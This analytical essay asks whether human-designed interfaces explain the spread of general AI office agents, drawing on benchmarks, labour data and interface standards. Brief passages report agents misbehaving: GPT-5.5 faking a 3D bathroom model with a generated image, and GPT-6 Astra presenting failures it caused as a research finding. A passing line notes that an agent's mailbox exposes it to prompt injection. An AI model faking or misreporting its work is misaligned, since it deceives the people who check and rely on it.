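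Aschenbrenner wrote that weaker AI models would need "tons of schlep", meaning tedious work to change workflows and build infrastructure around them. The drop-in worker would be "dramatically easier to integrate", because the firm already has a place for it. Firms might still be struggling to integrate the weaker models when the drop-in worker arrived, so the economic effect of AI could come in a jump.

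Suppose, for illustration, that redesigning an office around today's AI costs $120,000 and saves $10,000 a month. If a drop-in worker that makes the redesign worthless arrives after nine months, the firm has lost $30,000 and should have waited. If it arrives after two years, the firm has gained $120,000. The argument for skipping narrow tools therefore depends on firms expecting the drop-in worker soon. If it arrives late, a firm that waited for it has missed savings every month.

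It also depends on the agent being good enough to need little help. A firm can drop a new employee into a job because that person asks questions, remembers the answers and gradually needs less supervision. If a manager has to write down everything the agent should know and check all of its work, much of the tedious work of deploying it remains in a different form.

Developers have made more progress on computer use than on the rest of Aschenbrenner's list. Agents now outscore people on OSWorld's short desktop tasks and can work for hours, though their success rate on OSWorld 2.0 fell sharply as tasks got longer. It is harder to tell how well an agent learns how a particular company works, because few tests last long enough to measure it.

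The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes a similar case to start-up founders. Its article *The Rise of Computer Use and Agentic Coworkers* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents "plug in" at the level of the worker, so they fit existing workflows without a major IT project. It describes the main opportunity for start-ups as "automating work and capturing labor spend". The firm invests in companies that sell such products, so its optimism is weak evidence that customers want them.

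The article's concessions are more informative. It says a general agent is unlikely to cope with complex business software straight away, because companies set up the same program differently and may have no written instructions for it. It predicts that agents will do best at first in particular business functions, such as finance or sales, and that specialised start-ups will be better placed to adapt them than the developers of the general models. A sales agent adapted to one company's habits is still quite general, since it moves between email, documents and customer records. But it costs much more to install than "drop-in" implies, and the clinic could not use it to answer the phone.

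### Email and the telephone as interfaces

An office also has interfaces that belong to no particular program. To find out whether an insurer will pay for a scan, a clinic can use the insurer's website, or its API if there is one, but it can also phone or write.

Email and phone calls reach almost any organisation, and they accept ordinary language, so a clinic can ask something that no form has a box for. It may matter most that the two sides don't have to agree on formats, permissions or a shared standard. If 100 clinics each wanted a separate connection to each of 10 insurers, somebody would have to build 1,000 connections. With a common standard, the 110 organisations could each build one, but they would first have to agree on the standard. They can phone each other without building anything, which helps to explain why so many prior authorisations still depend on phone and fax.

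The reach claim is most convincing here. An agent that can write and talk can deal with a small firm that has no API and perhaps no website, and the firm doesn't need to know that the clinic has automated its side.

A voice agent typically turns the caller's speech into text, passes it to a language model and turns the reply back into speech, although some newer models process sound directly. The agent has to reply within about a second, or the caller starts talking again. It also has to stop talking when someone interrupts, and handle hold music and menus that require a key press.

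To move an appointment, the voice agent has to talk to someone and also change the booking system, through an API or a screen. The clinic controls that system and could give the agent a single command for moving appointments, so a voice agent can be a narrow tool even though its conversations are open-ended.

Ordinary language has drawbacks as an interface. An API rejects a date that does not exist, but a person on the phone may mishear "the fifteenth" as "the fiftieth" and guess. An email leaves a record that someone has to interpret, and a call leaves none unless one side records it. Anyone can write to an agent's mailbox, which exposes the agent to prompt injection. As more organisations use agents, two of them may end up slowly arranging an appointment in English over the phone because their owners never agreed on a direct connection. If that becomes common, the owners will have a good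 reason to build one.

### Agents with their own accounts

A firm can give an agent its own account instead of having it log in as the receptionist. The firm can then decide what that account may open and check a log to see which actions were the agent's. In 2025 Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, a product that gives agents identities in the directory firms already use for their staff.

Having its own account makes an agent look even more like an employee. Colleagues can message it, copy it into a discussion or assign it a job. AutoBuddy's simulated organisation works out access rights from each person's employment history, much as a real firm gives a new accountant access to its financial records. A firm could save effort by reusing those existing permissions for an agent, but this may give the agent access to all the financial records when it needs only the invoices.

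Personal agents work for an individual instead of a firm. OpenAI launched one called Dots for its more expensive subscriptions in September 2026, and on 2 December opened it to subscribers who pay $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, and can start these tasks without being asked. Meta offers a competing agent called Muse. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. Setting up an account takes a few minutes, so the figure is better evidence of curiosity than of how much work people hand over.

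For personal agents, the link between human interfaces and generality is fairly direct. One user may want to return shoes on Monday, argue with a landlord on Tuesday and book a restaurant on Wednesday. No user can get all three businesses to build APIs, and in the cost model, one general agent was the better option for such varied work. But these users are consumers buying a cheap subscription. Firms have more repetitive work and can pay for integrations, so their choices could be quite different.

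### Rules on telling people that a caller is an AI

A drop-in worker is valuable partly because people outside the firm deal with it as they would with a person. The law increasingly limits how far a firm can rely on this.

In the United States, older restrictions on robocalls apply to calls that use AI-generated voices. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled in February 2024 that these voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A firm that uses one to call people's mobile or home phones generally needs their consent first, with some exceptions, and the message must identify the business responsible. The ruling does not require the firm to disclose that the voice is an AI, though the FCC proposed such a requirement later in 2024. The restrictions cover calls that a firm makes, not calls it receives, such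 as when a patient phones a clinic and reaches a voice agent.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, applies to companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people. They must design these systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. It makes exceptions for cases where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and for some systems used in law enforcement. The rule covers both incoming and outgoing calls, as well as interactions that don't take place by telephone. It is less clear how it applies to an email that an agent writes and an employee glances at before sending.

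Neither set of rules stops firms from using voice agents. Disclosure may still make them less useful to firms, because a caller who learns that the voice is an AI can hang up or ask for a person. The firm then has to employ someone to take the calls of those who ask.

### What has happened to call centres

Call-centre employment should fall if agents replace people on the phone in large numbers, and so far it has fallen modestly. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that worldwide employment in October 2026 was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline followed more than a decade of growth, began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices,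 usually for less pay.

A fall of 5.3% in almost three years is much smaller than the wholesale replacement of a job. The timing is consistent with AI as a cause, but also with better self-service websites or earlier overhiring. The figures do not separate general agents from simple chatbots that can only track a parcel, so they are weak evidence on whether using the job role as an interface favours general agents. Employment also grew in the Philippines, where contact centres and similar businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to an industry association figure reported by The Straits Times.

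Two companies that moved early found that the job was larger than the part they had automated. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, and kept the assistant for routine questions.

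Klarna's assistant answered questions about payments, refunds and returns, so it was a fairly narrow tool built on a general model, not a drop-in worker in Aschenbrenner's sense. The company gave the common cases to the AI and the rest to people, as O2 and the European utility had done with their software robots a decade earlier.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had a quicker and more embarrassing reversal. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, admitting that its assessment had been wrong. The bot may have handled its own calls well, but the bank misjudged how much work would be left for staff.

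### Freelance projects as a test

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whole pieces of paid work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects, described in *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The projects came from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. They took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and were worth more than $144,000 in total, an average of about $600 each.

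An agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes 2026 tests in which agents worked for up to 24 hours per project on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. They could type commands, write code or use the screen. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Human judges then compared the finished work with what the freelancer had delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judged the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

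| Results published | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, the best at release | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic. In thirteen months, the best result rose from 2.5% of projects to about 40%. Some of the earlier increase came from better harnesses and larger budgets as well as better models, but a firm that buys an agent gets those improvements too.

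The cost comparison with freelancers has probably changed as well. With a budget of up to $150 per project, Fable 5 would have cost at most about $950 per acceptable project, compared with an average of $600 for a freelancer. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget gives a maximum of about $360. However, the projects that agents complete may be the cheaper ones, and the client also has to find out which two in five are acceptable.

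Checking agents' work is difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files, and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models' work. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. Until AI judges improve, an employer that replaces a designer with an agent still needs someone with enough skill to check the designs.

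Agents' success rates on the index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, unlike on OSWorld 2.0. Agents could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. So a firm cannot assume that an agent will manage the short tasks in a job and fail at the long ones.

The index is still a better test of a contractor than of an employee, because each project has a written brief and ends with a delivery. The agent does not have to notice that work needs doing or remember what a colleague decided last month. ORGWorld, another test, simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the agent must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026),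 Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%.

A success rate of nearly 70% is impressive for a test of this kind. But if each day were an independent attempt, the agent would get through a five-day week without a failed day only about 16% of the time. Few employers would keep a receptionist who failed that often, though they might still find an agent with that record useful as an assistant.

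### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks that its own employees do, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average.

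That does not mean they could take over 65% of the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which an employee who read only the summary might have believed.

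Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2's average had risen to 82%. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to keep their first attempt and to prefer their own work to better work by people.

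Epoch is small and its work is unusual, so a payroll department might get very different results. But its test has an advantage over most others, because the people who set the standard would have to use the work.

Epoch removed chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch now uses a general model to partly automate this one well-defined task in its daily work, while its employees still do the rest of their jobs.

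Other employers may rearrange the work that remains. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork of how AI affects freelance work, finds that clients are combining tasks in new ways and offering larger budgets for projects that involve AI. Both companies benefit from that finding. But if it is right, jobs are changing while developers try to build agents to fit them, and a firm that splits and recombines its jobs may have less use for an agent built to do a receptionist's old job.

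## Is it the interfaces that favour general agents over narrow tools?

General agents could spread even if every program had a good API. Developers may find it cheaper to train one general model than many specialised ones, and firms may want to remove the people who slow a process down. Investors may prefer products that replace paid labour, and AI companies may want to build general intelligence whatever their customers ask for. A firm with old software may therefore adopt a general agent for reasons unrelated to that software.

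These causes can all operate at once, but each makes a prediction that the others do not.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Cheaper training | Companies build even single-purpose products on general models, whatever interface the product uses |
| Slow human steps | Firms remove people first where speed is worth most, even from narrow systems |
| Investors | Start-ups sell "workers" for jobs with large wage bills, even if the product does only one task |
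| AI companies' aims | Companies build broader agents than their customers ask for |
| Human-shaped interfaces | General agents spread fastest where software has no machine access, and lose ground when an API appears |

### One general model or many special ones

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that advanced AI did not need to consist of general agents. It described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a text or driving a car. Some of these systems develop new services, so the collection as a whole can eventually do anything a general agent could.

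Drexler argues that customers pay for specific results, such as a translated contract or a finished design, and that no single service needs every skill. Separate services also have a safety advantage, because developers can test each one and use some to check the work of others. Drexler was mainly arguing against a self-improving agent, which is more extreme than an office agent that uses many programs, but the reasoning about customers applies to both. NYU's system for follow-up dates is a small example of separate services, in which one component reads the fax and another enters the date.

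Training costs are a problem for this picture. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that training a new model from scratch for every task would be extremely wasteful. In its made-up example, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. The two approaches cost the same for one task, but for ten tasks separate training costs $10 trillion and the general model costs $1.009 trillion.

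The industry has gone in this direction. UiPath, for example, built its screen agent on other companies' general models. But the essay predicts that specialisation will return, because a general model costs more to run than a specialised one. A company that has adapted a general model to translation will want to shrink it until it can do little besides translate.

Training costs therefore explain why a tool for copying follow-up dates would probably contain a general model, or a descendant of one, but not why the clinic would let the tool do anything else. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler still describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity", which people can direct through structured workflows. A general model confined to one workflow fits that description well.

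Language models could translate, summarise and write code before they could reliably operate a desktop. Human-shaped interfaces therefore cannot be why models became general, though they may affect how firms use them.

### The cost of waiting for a person

A tool AI gives an answer and leaves the action to a person, as a navigation app does when it suggests a route. An agent AI takes the action itself. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern, argues that competition will favour agents because having a person in the process slows it down.

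The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ the share of time taken by the part that stays the same

If a person takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. If the person takes up a tenth of the time, the software can make the system at most ten times faster.

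Suppose the clinic's software takes 54 seconds to read a fax and enter the date, and a clerk takes 6 seconds to approve the result. Removing the clerk would cut the time from 60 seconds to 54 and raise output by 11%. If the software became ten times faster, it would take 5.4 seconds, and the clerk would take up more than half of the new total of 11.4 seconds. Removing the clerk would then more than double output, even though the check takes no longer than before.

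People can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs during a game. At first the players chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 they were increasingly losing through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

How much this matters depends on the work. A trading firm may lose money if it waits a fraction of a second, but most follow-up dates can wait until the afternoon. The clerk could approve the dates in batches or check a sample after the software has entered them, and a second clerk could double the number of approvals. Amdahl's law limits the speedup much more when each decision has to wait for the one before it.

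The argument is also more about autonomy than generality. Gwern's examples include trading algorithms, chess programs, military drones and YouTube's video recommendations, each of which does one kind of work. Generality matters only if a person's role is to move work between narrow tools, because a single agent could then do every step. But ordinary software can often move the work too, as it did at NYU.

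Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to examine, which data to learn from and how long to think should learn more efficiently. An agent can also decide not to act, so in principle it can always do at least as well as a tool, but Gwern adds that it must have enough data to learn when acting does not help. This is a hard condition to meet in an office. In Stanford Medicine's example of the invalid order, many AI systems carried on when they should have stopped.

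One reply is that tools and agents specialise rather than compete. A language model acquires most of its ability by predicting text from a fixed collection, without acting, and developers then add a comparatively small amount of training to make it useful as an assistant or agent. This describes GPT-3.5 well but newer models less accurately, because developers now use much more reinforcement learning, including practice on copies of office software. Still, an agent's ability can come largely from passive prediction, so the success of agents as products does not show how much acting contributes to intelligence.

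### Two imagined economies

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much an economy might gain from agents by simulating growth from 2025 to 2045 under 1,000 sets of assumptions. In its "Tool World" scenario, AI helps human workers and researchers but never replaces them. In its "Agent World" scenario, AI can do their work, and firms can create more AI workers as computing power grows.

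Annual growth averages 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. By 2045, Agent World's output is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but a few simulations with explosive growth raise that average considerably. At the median growth rates of 2.0% and 4.6%, the ratio would be only about 1.7.

Much of the difference follows from how Sytsma defines the two worlds, as the report acknowledges. Sytsma assumes that the size of the human population limits Tool World, and that people in Agent World have already solved the problems of making AI safe. Tool World's systems are also both narrow and assistive, while Agent World's are both general and autonomous, so the simulation cannot show how much of the gain comes from generality. A large number of autonomous narrow systems, each working on one kind of research, would not fit either world.

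Sytsma also calculates how large Tool World's benefits in safety, stability or other areas outside the model would have to be to make up for its lower output until 2045. They would need to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk. That is a modest loss to accept if it avoids a catastrophe, but a large one if the danger turns out to be small.

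The model does not include screens, phone lines or old software. If its assumptions are even roughly right, governments and firms have a strong economic reason to let AI act on its own, whether or not the interfaces it uses were made for people.

### The appeal of an AI worker

Andreessen Horowitz hopes to capture money now spent on wages, and investors like it give start-ups a reason to describe their products as workers. Some software companies also report, anecdotally, pressure to add "agents" to products that do not need them, because investors are more interested in a cheap replacement for an employee than in a tool that makes employees better at their jobs.

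If investors are an important cause of the push for general agents, we would expect companies to describe even fairly narrow products as replacements for workers. Klarna did this when it compared its assistant to 700 full-time staff. This suggests that the hope of saving on wages affects how companies describe AI, but it is weaker evidence that this hope makes the products general.

The aims of AI companies are a more direct cause of generality. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI set out to build such systems years before it sold an agent that could use a screen. Drexler saw little practical value in general agents, but thought people would probably build them unless someone actively prevented it, because so many wanted to realise the idea.

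Cause and effect may even run the other way, with companies using human interfaces because they want general AI. In 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform on which AI systems practised games and web tasks by looking at the screen and using a simulated keyboard and mouse. OpenAI wanted general intelligence, and interfaces made for people offered a huge variety of tasks to train on.

The idea of an AI worker may also lead developers to make agents more independent than is useful. A clinic employs a receptionist to answer calls, keep records correct and book appointments, and one person can switch between these tasks. Developers who start from the job title may build an agent that decides for itself what to work on next, even though a few limited services might meet the clinic's needs and each would be easier for the clinic to check.

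The job title has practical advantages. Firms already budget by headcount, and a firm that replaces a worker first can use the savings to pay for reorganising the work later. Aschenbrenner's case for the drop-in worker similarly relies on the organisation not having to change much at the start.

Supporters also point out that automating most of a job leaves a person as the bottleneck. But by Amdahl's law, if AI does 90% of the work on each case almost instantly, one person can handle up to ten times as many cases. Many employers would be happy with that, at least until a competitor automated the rest of the job.

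### Programmers adopted agents first

General agents spread first among programmers. If human-shaped interfaces were the main cause of their spread, the agents should have caught on first in places such as clinics, insurers and banks, which have a lot of closed software.

Some of the best usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses millions of interactions with the coding agent Claude Code and through Anthropic's public API. Nearly half of the API tool calls (requests by the model to do something, such as read a file or run a test) were for software engineering, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do* reports that customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for only a few per cent.

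Programmers then gave agents more valuable work. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and estimated that the value of a typical task had risen by about 25%. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

Programmers keep most of their work in text files and run many of their tools with typed commands. Coding agents therefore rarely need a GUI, so the fact that using one avoids the work of building an API cannot explain much of their success. Coding agents were already popular when GitHub added computer use to Copilot in October 2026.

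The share of tool calls probably overstates programming's share of the useful work, because a coding agent may make hundreds of small tool calls in an hour, while an agent that answers a customer's email may need only two or three. The share may also be high because Anthropic's models are especially popular with programmers. And clinics may have wanted general agents but found them too unreliable with screens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed 37% of OSWorld's short desktop tasks in October 2025.

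Programming has advantages besides its interfaces. A programmer can run tests to check much of an agent's work and can undo a bad change. The major customer databases used in sales have had APIs for years, yet sales accounted for only a few per cent of the tool calls, so good machine access was evidently not enough by itself. The cost of checking may matter more, which would fit the earlier cost model, where mistakes cost more than the AI model.

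A supporter of the interface explanation could reply that programmers' tools are human-shaped too. People designed the command line for typing, and a coding agent often reads the same bug reports as human programmers and submits its changes for the same review. This is a fair point, but it means that agents went first to the human interfaces that software could use most easily. The cost argument predicts that agents would be most attractive where the alternative was most expensive to build.

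Programmers have also let agents work alone for longer. In three months, Claude Code's longest stretches of working alone grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and TechRadar reports that the change was not limited to the newest models. Growing trust is one likely reason. The longer stretches fit Gwern's account, because an agent loses time when it has to wait for a programmer's approval, and they have nothing to do with closed software.

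### Learning a task once and replaying it

An ordinary computer-use agent works out every click again, even after processing thousands of faxes of the same kind. Several newer systems use a general model to learn a task, then complete most later runs without the model.

In *GPA*, Zhao, Liew and colleagues (2026) describe a system built by the software company Salesforce. A person does a task once while GPA records the screen and every action. A language model then labels the steps and identifies the values that should change each time, such as a name typed into a form. On later runs, small programs on the user's computer find each button and carry out the steps without a language model.

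GPA finds a button partly by what surrounds it. Suppose a form has several identical tick boxes, and the person ticked the one 40 pixels to the left of the word "Edit". If the window's contents are now 1.5 times as wide, the right box should be about 60 pixels to the left of that word. GPA compares possible positions by how well the nearby labels fit, and it clicks only if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it waits a second and tries again, stopping after several attempts.

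In a pilot study of 16 tasks, including flight bookings and business forms, GPA succeeded every time and took an average of 34 seconds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, working from a written version of the same demonstration, succeeded 89.4% of the time and took 329 seconds. The study was small, Salesforce ran it, and recordings work best on tasks that someone has just demonstrated. But the results show that software can sometimes use human interfaces well without general skills at run time.

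GPA could also be useless to the clinic if the program makes users click through a calendar to enter follow-up dates and doesn't let them type. GPA cannot work out how many months to move forward, so it can select only the date in the recording.

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) turns the steps of a task an agent has completed into a small program that it can replay. When adding a phone contact, for example, the program checks that the "First name" field is visible before typing a name, and it can accept a different name next time. If a check fails, the agent takes over from the current screen. On web tasks, replaying a program was 8.5 to 13 times faster than having the agent solve the task again.

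A stored program can run to the end without completing its task. In one test, a program filled in a contact form and pressed Save, but no contact appeared. PreAct therefore runs each new program again from a clean start and keeps it only if a separate test confirms the result. When agents repeated a set of 15 Android tasks, those with this check solved an average of 1.2 more tasks than the first time. Those without it solved 1.4 fewer because they reused faulty programs.

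Creating and checking a program added 162% to the time of the first run on Android and 217% on the desktop. If replays on both platforms were 8.5 times faster, the system would make up the lost time after two or three repeats. The check would be harder to arrange in an office, though. Li could reset the computer and use a benchmark's own test of the result, but a clinic usually has no such test, and running a task twice could send a patient the same letter twice.

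Vendors are already selling this approach. Cyberdesk, a start-up, says a customer uses its agent to enter patient data into OpenDental, an old dental record program. The agent learns the steps and repeats them at almost no cost, calling an AI model only when something unexpected happens, such as a pop-up window. *AutoRPA*, a paper presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, describes a similar method for turning an agent's decisions into reusable RPA code.

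This changes the break-even calculation. Suppose the clinic pays $5,000 for a system whose learned routine handles 90% of faxes at 5 cents each, while an agent handles the rest at $1 each. The average cost is 14.5 cents a run. After about 1,200 runs, the system becomes cheaper than using the agent for every fax, and a $15,000 script becomes cheaper than the system only after about 105,000 runs. These figures assume that the routine detects the faxes it can't handle. If it enters wrong dates instead, much of the saving could disappear.

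Some work still needs a general model throughout. *UI-Mate* (2026) also starts from a recorded demonstration, but it gives the agent a list of subtasks without screen coordinates. The agent reads the current screen at every step, so it can cope if the vendor has moved a field. The clinic would pay to use the model on every run, which makes more sense for a program that changes often than for one that has looked the same for twenty years.

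Salesforce's *From One Demo to Reliable Automation* predicts that firms will use agents for new tasks and recordings for repetitive ones, much as Microsoft advises its customers to combine agents with RPA. It also proposes letting an agent call a recorded workflow through MCP. The agent might work out from an email who should attend a meeting, then start a recording that creates the calendar entry. The agent would choose the workflow and supply the names, and the recording would determine the clicks. Like Microsoft, Salesforce has a commercial interest in its advice.

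### Which parts of the generality claim survive?

If every software vendor added a complete API overnight, programmers would go on using coding agents much as they do now. AI companies would still train general models because so many products can share the cost, and trading firms would still want to remove people from fast decisions. Human-shaped interfaces are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the spread of general agents so far.

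The clinic would notice a bigger difference, because a cheap narrow tool could enter its follow-up dates. But the clinic would still receive faxes about the wrong patient and letters that fit no category, and dealing with those takes general skills even if every program has an API. Human-shaped interfaces and varied work usually occur together, because firms give people varied jobs. This makes it easy to attribute to the interfaces an effect that comes from the variety of the work.

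A system that works through human interfaces still needs general skills when it first learns a task on an unfamiliar screen and when something unexpected happens. A fixed routine may be enough for the thousands of ordinary runs in between, as robotic process automation had already shown on stable screens. A firm could therefore buy a general agent and use it mostly to set up and repair narrow tools.

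The claim that general agents win because of interfaces holds best for offices with many rare tasks spread across closed programs from different vendors, as the cost model suggested. Such offices may be common, but the usage data do not yet show them leading the adoption of agents. If they adopt general agents faster than sales teams whose software has good APIs, and mistakes are about equally costly in both, that would considerably strengthen the interface explanation.

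## Will owners of software rebuild it for agents, or keep them out?

The clinic cannot decide alone how an agent will reach its record program. The vendor might add a machine interface, tolerate agents that use the ordinary screen, or forbid and block them. A website's owner has the same options, and which one makes sense depends largely on how they earn money.

### How the owner gets paid

Take an online shop that makes an average profit of $2 on the goods in each order, plus $1 from sellers who pay to appear near the top of the search results (the figures are invented). A shopping agent that ignores adverts still brings in the $2. If the shop blocks the agent, some of its users will shop in person instead and bring in $3 each, while the others will buy elsewhere. If p is the share who shop in person, blocking pays when

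p × $3 > $2

so more than two-thirds of them have to come back. A shop that dominates its market might manage that, but a small one probably couldn't. A news site that earns only from adverts gets nothing from an agent's visit, so it has little to lose by blocking. A wholesaler that carries no adverts would just lose orders.

In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) expect this kind of conflict between agents that imitate human visitors and businesses that rely on advertising. They also point out that even when a website's owner welcomes agents, an agent can ask only for what the existing web forms allow. A caterer's website may have only a contact form, and the staff work out the menu and price with the customer afterwards. An interface designed for agents could take the whole request and return a quote, which gives some owners a reason to build one.

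Many business programs charge a fee for each user account. Suppose a clinic group pays for 20 accounts at $50 a month each. If an agent with one account takes over the work of 15 people, the group needs only six accounts, and the vendor's monthly income from it falls from $1,000 to $300. The vendor could recover the $700 by selling access to an API at 10 cents an operation, if the agent carried out 7,000 operations a month. But the group would save money by having the agent keep using the screen interface, which its $50 account already covers. A vendor that wants to sell API access may therefore need to ban agents from ordinary accounts.

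An owner can also offer its own agent. Amazon has a shopping assistant called Rufus, and Expedia has a travel assistant called Romie. Customers still have to use the company's site or app to reach them, so the company keeps control of what customers see.

Rothschild and colleagues think both kinds of agent will eventually be replaced by customers' agents that deal directly with businesses' agents. Large companies might confine these dealings to their own platforms, much as app stores do now, or any agent might be able to contact any other, as on the web. Advertising could survive in a different form, because whoever matches customers' agents with businesses could charge for a higher ranking. These are forecasts, and the essay contains no data on how owners have behaved so far.

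### What the Model Context Protocol does

The most common way to rebuild software for agents in 2026 is to add an MCP server. If the clinic's vendor ran one, an AI assistant would first request the server's list of tools. The list might include a tool for setting a follow-up date, with a plain-English description and its required inputs, a patient number and a date. To use it, the AI model writes the tool's name and the inputs. The assistant sends these to the server, which either makes the change and returns the result or returns an error.

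An MCP server usually passes requests to an API, so somebody still has to build an API for a twenty-year-old program that lacks one. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the MCP standard, reports that David Soria Parra, who helped create it, told a conference that developers had been writing the same integration again and again for different AI systems. With MCP, a vendor can build one server for all the AI products that support it, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot.

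Use of MCP has grown very quickly. In December 2025, *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reported over 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building MCP connections, and 10,000 active servers. By July 2026, monthly downloads had passed 400 million and Claude's own directory listed more than 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' tool calls in August reached 98 times their January level, after more than doubling in a month.

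These figures come from organisations that promote MCP, and it is hard to tell how much useful work they represent. One developer's automated systems can download the same kit many times a day. The 98-fold rise has no published starting number, and OpenAI was making connected tools easier to find during the same period. The figures show that many owners and developers are willing to build for agents, but not how many of the programs that lacked an API in January had one by August.

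The standard is also still changing. Before a July 2026 release, some servers had to keep a record of what an agent had already asked. Now any of an owner's machines can answer any request, which makes it cheaper to handle large numbers of agents. Sending files, a fairly basic need for a clinic that receives its results by fax, remains awkward. Developers who want an agent to save a PDF to cloud storage have had to invent their own method, though a draft of a common one appeared alongside the Model Context Protocol Blog's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

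The companies that support MCP fit the argument about revenue, at least loosely. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* lists Amazon Web Services, which sells computing that agents use heavily, among the foundation's supporters. By then, Amazon was also suing to keep an agent out of its shop, which sells adverts.

### Newer software is easier for agents to use

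*A Decade in a Day*, published in October 2026, uses old releases of the same software to test what makes an interface good for agents. The researchers wrote or collected 255 tasks in six programs: LibreOffice's word processor and slide editor, the drawing program Inkscape, the 3D program Blender, the mapping program QGIS and the design program FreeCAD. They ran the tasks on four releases of each program, keeping the agent, the instructions and the scoring the same. The agents worked without seeing a screen, by writing code for each program's software development kit (SDK), the interface its makers provide for programmers.

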